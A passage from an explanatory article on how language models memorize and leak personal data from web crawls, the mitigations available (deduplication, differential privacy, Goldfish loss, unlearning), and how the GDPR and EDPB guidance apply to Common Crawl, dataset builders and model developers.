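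People do not normally prompt a model with the start of a training document. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared this standard kind of test prompt with ordinary ones on OLMo 3 and two smaller models, all with public training data. Given the start of a training document, the models reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text in 9.0% to 13.6% of outputs. With everyday sentences as prompts, the rate was 0.4% to 0.9%. With no prompt at all, OLMo 3 reproduced that much in 41.4% of outputs, but most of the long matches the researchers inspected were computer code and coding exercises. The study did not look for personal data, and its 50-token threshold would miss an email address on its own. It also tested the models before any chatbot training.

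*Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) calls word-for-word reproduction of training data "overrated" as a privacy threat, especially for text that occurs fewer than four times. The single-copy results from Hubble support this. The standard test also assumes the attacker already has the text leading up to a phone number, and someone with that text can usually read the number too. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that its audit saw no personal information in the outputs it classified as memorized, so the rate was below what the audit could detect.

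The opposing argument is that even a low rate of reproduction can expose many phone numbers when the corpus is large. At the 0.23% rate that Luo and colleagues measured, a model would reproduce about 9 million of the roughly 4 billion phone numbers in the English part of mC4. This figure is only illustrative, because most of their hits were probably guesses and many numbers occur repeatedly. But even if only one hit in a hundred came from memorization, the total would exceed 90,000. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) also points out that failing to extract a text does not prove that the model has not memorized it.

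The first argument seems right for people whose details appear on one or two pages. The presence of their details in a dataset is only weak evidence that a model will leak them. The number of copies is a better predictor, so the people at risk include both public figures and private people whose details directory sites have republished.

### What happens when other people's data change

A person's risk can also depend on other people's data. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each only once. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 (gave the existing model a short round of further training) on this text. Then they prompted it with 25,000 snippets from Common Crawl and looked for the inserted addresses in its output.

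Researchers extracted 57 addresses when the training text contained half of them, and 283 when it contained all of them. Some of the increase came from addresses that had also been in the smaller set. In one group, about 7.5 times as many addresses could be extracted once the others were added. Similar names seem to be the main cause. In a related experiment, 177 addresses became extractable only after the model had trained on later text. When the researchers removed the parts of that text with matching names and repeated the training, all but 10 of those addresses could no longer be extracted.

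Removing the addresses of people who opt out can also expose those of people who have not. The researchers deleted every address they had extracted, fine-tuned the original model again and repeated the prompts. The deleted addresses no longer appeared, but new ones did, and it took four rounds of deletion and fine-tuning before the same prompts produced none. The newly exposed addresses had been close to extractable from the start. The effect may be much weaker in models trained from scratch on Common Crawl data, where a single address is a far smaller part of the training text.

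### Preventing memorization and deleting data afterwards

Removing duplicates from training data takes fewer resources than any other defense against memorization. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found that models trained on deduplicated text output memorized passages about ten times less often, with equal or better accuracy. Deduplication can miss text that is similar but not identical, and *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) cites evidence that even heavily modified copies add to memorization.

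Differential privacy mathematically guarantees that a trained model would be nearly the same without any one training example. During training, the developer limits how much each example can change the model and adds random noise. Google trained VaultGemma this way from the start, and *VaultGemma* (2025) reports no detectable memorization. The paper acknowledges that the model's quality still lags behind that of models trained without differential privacy, and Google's announcement compared its usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The protection also fails for documents that appear many times in the training data, as *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024) notes.

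The developers of the Swiss project Apertus remove personally identifiable information from the training text, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). They also apply robots.txt retroactively. If a site blocks crawlers this year, they drop earlier captures of its pages too, even though Common Crawl keeps them. This rule removes little data, for example about 2% of one large image-and-text dataset.

Apertus also uses a training method called Goldfish loss, which does not train the model to predict about one token in 50 and omits the same tokens each time a passage recurs. If the model later starts to reproduce the passage, it will often get an omitted token wrong. *Apertus* (2025) reports that this kept word-for-word recall low in test models with up to 8 billion parameters and did not reduce their performance on other tasks. Recall still rose slightly in the largest model for the passages repeated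 most often.

This probably works better for long passages than for contact details. If an email address is eight tokens long and each token has a 2% chance of falling in a gap, the model learns from the complete address about 85% of the time. Gap positions also depend on the preceding text, so an address that appears on several different pages will tend to have gaps in different places. Removing the address beforehand is likely to help Amsel more.

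Deleting data from a finished model is much harder. The surest way is to retrain the model without the data, which is too expensive to repeat for every request. Unlearning methods adjust the existing model instead. Wei and colleagues tried three of them on a Hubble model, and all three weakened its memorization of the targeted biographies, but also of others it was supposed to keep. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that supposedly unlearned personal information could still be recovered from the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read these scores.

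Even retraining a model without the data can fail if similar text remains. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that a model could still reproduce, word for word, a significant number of the 1,000 sequences removed from its training data. Cooper and colleagues argue that other studies with similar results overlooked near-duplicates in the data. A developer who wanted to remove Amsel's details completely would therefore have to find every page that repeats them.

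## What the GDPR requires of archives, dataset builders and model developers

The GDPR covers public information too, so an organization that copies Ruth Amsel's staff page needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6, and so does every organization that reuses the copy. Most of the duties fall on the controller, the person or organization that decides why and how to process the data.

Suppose Amsel's college is in Ireland. Common Crawl may be a controller of her data, and so may the builder of a derived dataset and a company that trains a model on that dataset. The company's duties are the easiest to establish if it has an office in the EU or sells its chatbot there. Common Crawl's duties to her depend on whether the GDPR applies to it at all.

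### Whether the GDPR reaches Common Crawl

Common Crawl chooses which pages to collect and publishes the copies, so it very probably counts as a controller. The EU's Court of Justice reads the term broadly. In a case about the online marketplace Russmedia, it treated the site's operator as a controller of sensitive data in a user's advertisement. A commentary on LexBlog warns against overstating that judgment's value as precedent, but Common Crawl, unlike Russmedia, selects the material it publishes.

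Thomas Helbing's *Territorial Scope (Article 3 GDPR)* explains that the GDPR applies to processing in the context of an establishment in the EU, wherever the processing happens. It also applies to organizations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behavior.

Common Crawl gives only a California address, but an establishment need not be a registered office. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which national data protection authorities agree on common interpretations, says in its *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR (Article 3)* (2018) that even one employee in the EU can sometimes be enough. So it could matter where Common Crawl's staff work and what they do there.

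The rule on offering services fits Common Crawl poorly. A free service can count, but it must be offered to the people whose data the organization processes. Common Crawl offers its archive to researchers and developers, and Amsel, who appears in the archive, does not use it.

Monitoring is a more plausible basis for applying the GDPR to Common Crawl after a British ruling on Clearview, a US company that scraped photographs from the web for facial recognition. In *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the Upper Tribunal held that the GDPR can cover a controller whose processing is related to monitoring by somebody else. By that reasoning, Common Crawl might be covered if people who download the archive use it to monitor Europeans. However, Clearview built its database to identify people, while Common Crawl releases a general collection, and training a language model is not obviously monitoring.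 The ruling also does not bind EU courts.

Common Crawl's privacy policy defines personal data almost exactly as the GDPR does, but does not mention the GDPR, a legal basis or an EU representative. Article 27 generally requires organizations to appoint a representative if the GDPR covers them only because they target people in the EU. In February 2024, Swift suggested in *Questions about little-known US web scraper could mean increased legal scrutiny* that Common Crawl might attract more legal attention. Publishers have since pursued Common Crawl over copyright, but no data protection authority appears to have published a decision on it.

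California's consumer privacy law generally covers only for-profit businesses that meet certain thresholds, so a nonprofit such as Common Crawl is normally exempt. Unlike the GDPR, the law also excludes much publicly available information from its definition of personal information.

### Archiving, research and free expression

If the GDPR does apply, Common Crawl could invoke several of its provisions on archiving and research. Article 17 allows a controller to refuse to erase data if doing so would prevent or seriously impair archiving in the public interest or scientific research. Removing one staff page from billions of pages is very unlikely to have that effect. Common Crawl also may not qualify as a public-interest archive, because the GDPR's preamble describes such archives as bodies with a legal obligation to preserve records, and Common Crawl archives the web by choice. Researchers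 who use the data for a particular study have a stronger claim to the research provisions than an organization that supplies data to everyone.

Article 85 requires EU countries to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and the exemptions for journalism and academic work differ by country. A Finnish case suggests that bulk publication gets limited protection. Two companies had published the tax details of about 1.2 million people, which were public under Finnish law, and the authorities stopped them from publishing on that scale. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found that this did not violate the companies' freedom of expression. The case shows that lawful public access to individual records does not automatically justify republishing all of them. The comparison with Common Crawl is imperfect, because its archive is far more varied than a list of incomes and much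 of it is journalism.

Common Crawl would also need a legal basis for the archive itself. It could cite the benefits to researchers, since the interests of third parties count. But the GDPR requires a specified purpose, and Common Crawl's policy gives none beyond making the data available to others. An archive for named kinds of research would be easier to defend than one for any use.

### Who the draft scraping guidelines cover

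The most detailed official interpretation is the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted as a draft on July 7, 2026. The EDPB took comments until October 30 and does not appear to have published a final version. The final guidelines will not be binding law, but national authorities will probably follow them.

The EDPB's draft covers private organizations that scrape the web to train generative AI, and those that reuse a dataset someone else has scraped. Paragraph 4 excludes "data brokers" who scrape data, "just hold data sets available for other organisations" and do not intend to train models themselves. The EDPB does not name Common Crawl, but the description appears to fit it, although "broker" sounds commercial. A dataset builder that trains no models might fall outside the draft for the same reason.

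This would not exempt either of them from the GDPR. According to paragraph 5, "excluded situations" may still fall under data protection law. That caveat directly follows a different exclusion, for an organization's own data, but the law firm REVERA's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* applies it to data brokers too. That must be right, since guidelines cannot narrow the regulation they interpret.

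The US campaign group EPIC objected to the exclusion in its October 30 comments. It argued that recommendations for steps before scraping, such as limiting the scope and assessing risks, will not reach brokers who collect data for many purposes. This is a serious gap for Common Crawl's data, because a developer who downloads an old snapshot cannot change how CCBot collected it.

Paragraph 19 makes the scraper and the AI developer responsible, in principle, for their own processing. Common Crawl would be responsible for collecting and publishing Amsel's page, and the developer for training on it. The scraper is not normally responsible for what others later do with the data, and the developer cannot justify its own use of the data by pointing out that somebody else scraped it. A dataset builder that decides what to select and publish would presumably also be a separate controller.

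### Legitimate interests and an old snapshot

Suppose a company with an office in Dublin wants to train a commercial chatbot on a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. It cannot realistically obtain consent from everyone whose personal data the snapshot contains. The absence of a robots.txt file does not count as consent, as the EDPB states, and neither does publishing information on an open page. The company will therefore probably rely on legitimate interests, which has three conditions.

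The company must pursue an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real, a condition that should be easy to meet. Developing a conversational assistant can qualify. For a general-purpose model whose uses are still undecided, the EDPB recommends describing the objective, including whether it is commercial or scientific.

The processing must also be necessary, so the company has to consider whether a less intrusive method would work as well. A large dataset is not unlawful in itself, but the company could remove phone numbers and email addresses, leave out sites likely to hold financial or location data, and use synthetic text for some purposes. Pattern filters miss much personal data, but they are easy to run, and a company that trained on the raw snapshot would struggle to show that it needed Amsel's email address.

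Finally, the interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the company's interest. Whether they do depends on how sensitive the data are, how training could affect people and what they could reasonably have expected. The EDPB thinks people are more likely to expect reuse when they published the information themselves. In its most favorable example, a developer uses only freely accessible content that people have "manifestly made" public, limits memorization, names its sources and helps people exercise their rights. Amsel's employer published her details, so that example does not cover her page or the many similar pages in a Common Crawl snapshot.

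The snapshot's age also weakens the company's case. Few people posting in 2019 would have expected their pages to train commercial chatbots, and Amsel may have changed jobs since, which would be a problem under the GDPR's accuracy principle. The EDPB wants developers to exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping, but does not say whether to judge this by a site's robots.txt at the time of the crawl or at the time of training. Using the current file, as the developers of Apertus do, would be safer. In *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* (2026), the scraping company Zyte, which has a commercial interest, objects to giving robots.txt legal weight.

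If the balancing test goes against the company, it can add safeguards. The draft suggests deduplication, an opt-out list that people can join before collection, and leaving out public directories of names and contact details. Leaving out directories would remove the phone lists found in C4, and perhaps Amsel's page. These suggestions are somewhat inconsistent, because extra safeguards are supposed to go beyond what the GDPR already requires, yet the draft includes excluding data that the company should not have collected.

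The Higher Regional Court of Cologne in Germany was more lenient toward a developer on May 23, 2025, when it refused a consumer organization's request to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. According to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, the judges accepted that less intrusive alternatives would produce an "inferior product". They reasoned that because the posts were already public, their disclosure posed no additional risk, and they gave weight to Meta's removal of identifying details and its opt-outs.

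The Dublin company could make the same argument about necessity, but Meta's other arguments would support it less well. Meta could tell users about the training through their accounts, and those users could make their posts private. Amsel has no account with the company and may never hear of it. The argument that disclosure adds no risk also does not account for the loss of obscurity that worries Solove and Hartzog. The Cologne decision is final for the injunction, but PwC Legal points out that it rests on a summary assessment and that full proceedings could end differently.

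A company that filters the snapshot thoroughly, respects current robots.txt files and accepts opt-outs before training therefore has a defensible case, while one that trains on the snapshot as it is probably does not.

### Telling people, and finding them

Article 14 normally requires a controller to inform people when it obtains their data from another source, but makes an exception where informing them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB tells controllers to weigh that effort for the dataset as a whole, considering the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards. It warns commercial developers not to rely on the exception routinely.

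In one of its examples, a developer who collects discussion posts going back 20 years, without direct identifiers, need not contact the thousands or millions of people who wrote them. In another, a developer who collects recent posts from a closed group of 5,000 people, with full names and email addresses, must write to each of them. A Common Crawl snapshot has the scale of the first example but often contains names and email addresses, as in the second. Emailing everyone whose address appears would be absurd, and would require building a huge contact list. But the developer in the first example also excludes pages that directly identify people, and almost no web-scale dataset does this.

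A controller that uses the exception must still publish a notice explaining its sources and people's rights. The EDPB recommends a searchable list of scraped web addresses with collection dates, and a link to whoever did the scraping. A developer using Common Crawl could supply most of this by naming the snapshot and linking to the index, though Amsel would still need to know the address of her page to look it up.

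Under Article 11, a controller that does not need to identify the people in its data does not have to gather more information just to do so. Several rights, including access and erasure, do not apply until the person supplies enough information to be identified. Amsel could supply her email address or the address of the page. Article 11 does not suspend the right to object, which is in Article 21.

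### Sensitive data

Article 9 prohibits processing data about health, sexual orientation, religion, political opinions and some other matters unless a specific exception applies. One exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves. It might cover a politician's statement of party membership, but not the clinical photographs of Lapine in LAION-5B. No filter can reliably find all such data in a web crawl, so a strict reading could make nearly any large crawl unlawful.

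The EDPB looks to *GC and Others*, a 2019 Court of Justice judgment on search engines, to limit this prohibition. The Court held that the prohibition applies to a search engine operator only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", in practice when somebody asks it to review a search result. The EDPB thinks this reasoning can also cover sensitive data that a developer collects incidentally while training a model. The processing must resemble a search engine's in relevant ways, the developer must not intend to collect the data, and the data must be difficult or impossible to detect beforehand. The developer must also filter before collection, delete any sensitive data it finds, test the model against extraction and monitor its output. If Amsel plausibly shows that a passage reveals information about her health, the developer should delete it from the dataset.

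Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) notes that the EDPB admits that controllers may not know what they have collected and cannot easily make a model unlearn it, but that the EDPB's requirements do not always take this into account. The analogy with search engines is also loose, because a search engine can remove a link without removing the page, whereas a training dataset contains a copy of the page and a model may memorize it.

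Common Crawl collects pages much like a search engine does. Hiding an entry in its index is similar to removing a search result, but would probably not satisfy *GC and Others*, because the sensitive text would still be in the bulk download.

### Objection and erasure

Under Article 21, a person can object, for reasons connected with their own situation, to processing based on legitimate interests. The controller must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override the person's interests. Article 17 gives a right to erasure if the objection succeeds, if the data are no longer necessary or if the processing was unlawful. The controller must normally respond within a month, with up to two more for complex requests. The EDPB (2026) describes erasure as one of the rights people exercise most often, and 32 authorities examined in 2025 how controllers handle it.

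These rules are stricter than Common Crawl's policy, which sets no deadline and allows refusal for disproportionate technical effort. Article 17 has no exception for file formats that make deletion difficult. A controller can refuse a manifestly excessive request, but a request to remove one staff page isn't excessive. If Common Crawl is subject to the GDPR and Amsel's objection succeeds, Common Crawl would probably have to rewrite the files that contain her page.

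When a controller has made personal data public and must erase them, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers that the person wants copies and links removed. Article 19 also requires it to tell each recipient of the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Common Crawl can't notify everyone who has downloaded its files because it doesn't know who they all are. It could publish a removal list that dataset builders could use to identify the pages in their copies. Ideally, the list would contain cryptographic fingerprints instead of readable addresses, so that other people couldn't easily use it to find the pages.

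Each builder and developer remains responsible for its own copy. Amsel may have to write to all of them, including those she has never heard of, because telling a recipient about her request does not erase the recipient's copy.

LAION's answer that it hosts no images would probably not settle such a request. A link to a recognizable photograph of a person can itself be personal data, and the Court of Justice decided in 2014 that Google may have to remove links to pages that lawfully stay online. LAION is based in Germany, so the GDPR applies to it. Technology's Legal Edge's *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (2025) reports that a Hamburg appeal court rejected a photographer's copyright claim against LAION over the same dataset in December 2025. But permission to copy a photograph under copyright law does not provide a legal basis under the GDPR for processing the data of the person in it.

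### When a model counts as personal data

Erasure from a trained model is relevant only if the model contains personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted on December 17, 2024, the EDPB concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and left national authorities to decide case by case. For a model to be anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract training data about individuals directly from it must be insignificant, as must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident. Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

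This test makes the experiments on memorization legally important. The version of ChatGPT that revealed memorized personal information in an attack costing about $200 would have had difficulty passing. A model trained on deduplicated and filtered text has a better chance, but the test sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". Developers also have to document their own tests, and finding nothing shows only that the attacks they tried failed.

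Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that language models store no personal data. It reportedly abandoned that position at the Cologne hearing on Meta in May 2025.

If a developer trained a model unlawfully but the model is truly anonymous, the opinion treats its later use as outside the GDPR, so the earlier violation does not affect the lawfulness of that use. If the model does contain personal data, an authority could order corrective measures, up to deletion of the model. Alston & Bird's *EU Regulators Outline GDPR Requirements for AI Web Scraping* notes that companies using someone else's model can also face enforcement if they fail to check whether its developer processed personal data unlawfully.

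Even an anonymous model can produce personal data, for example by guessing Amsel's email address correctly. The company running the chatbot would then have to deal with the output, probably by blocking it.

### Enforcement and proposed changes

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. Among other violations, it found that OpenAI had not shown that it had identified a legal basis for training the models behind ChatGPT before processing personal data. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled the decision on March 18, 2026.

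The court held that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases, and the Irish authority had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The court did not decide whether the training was lawful or rule on OpenAI's arguments about its legal basis, although an early commentary, Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), described the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision.

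The commentary *Establish, Then Escape?* argues that the ruling may leave no authority able to act. The violations the Garante had kept to handle itself ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment, and it is doubtful whether the Irish authority can punish them. If other courts follow the Rome court, a company could escape a pending fine by opening an EU office in time. Common Crawl appears to have no such office, so it would have no lead authority, and any national authority that considered it covered by the GDPR could investigate it.

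Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead GDPR regulator for many of the large US companies. According to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*, the commission required Meta and LinkedIn to improve their safeguards for AI training but has neither approved their processing nor found it compliant. It also opened an inquiry into whether X lawfully used public posts to train its Grok models. All three cases concern platforms training AI on their own users' data, so even a clear outcome would leave questions about scraped archives unanswered.

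The EU may amend the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, a package whose AI Act amendments are already law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the data part on October 21, 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that a new article would expressly allow developers to process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interests. Many already rely on that basis, so the main effect would be to end the dispute over whether they may. The member states would keep the current definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The privacy group noyb calls the plan "digital expropriation" in *AI*.

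None of this is in force. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate a final text with the member states.
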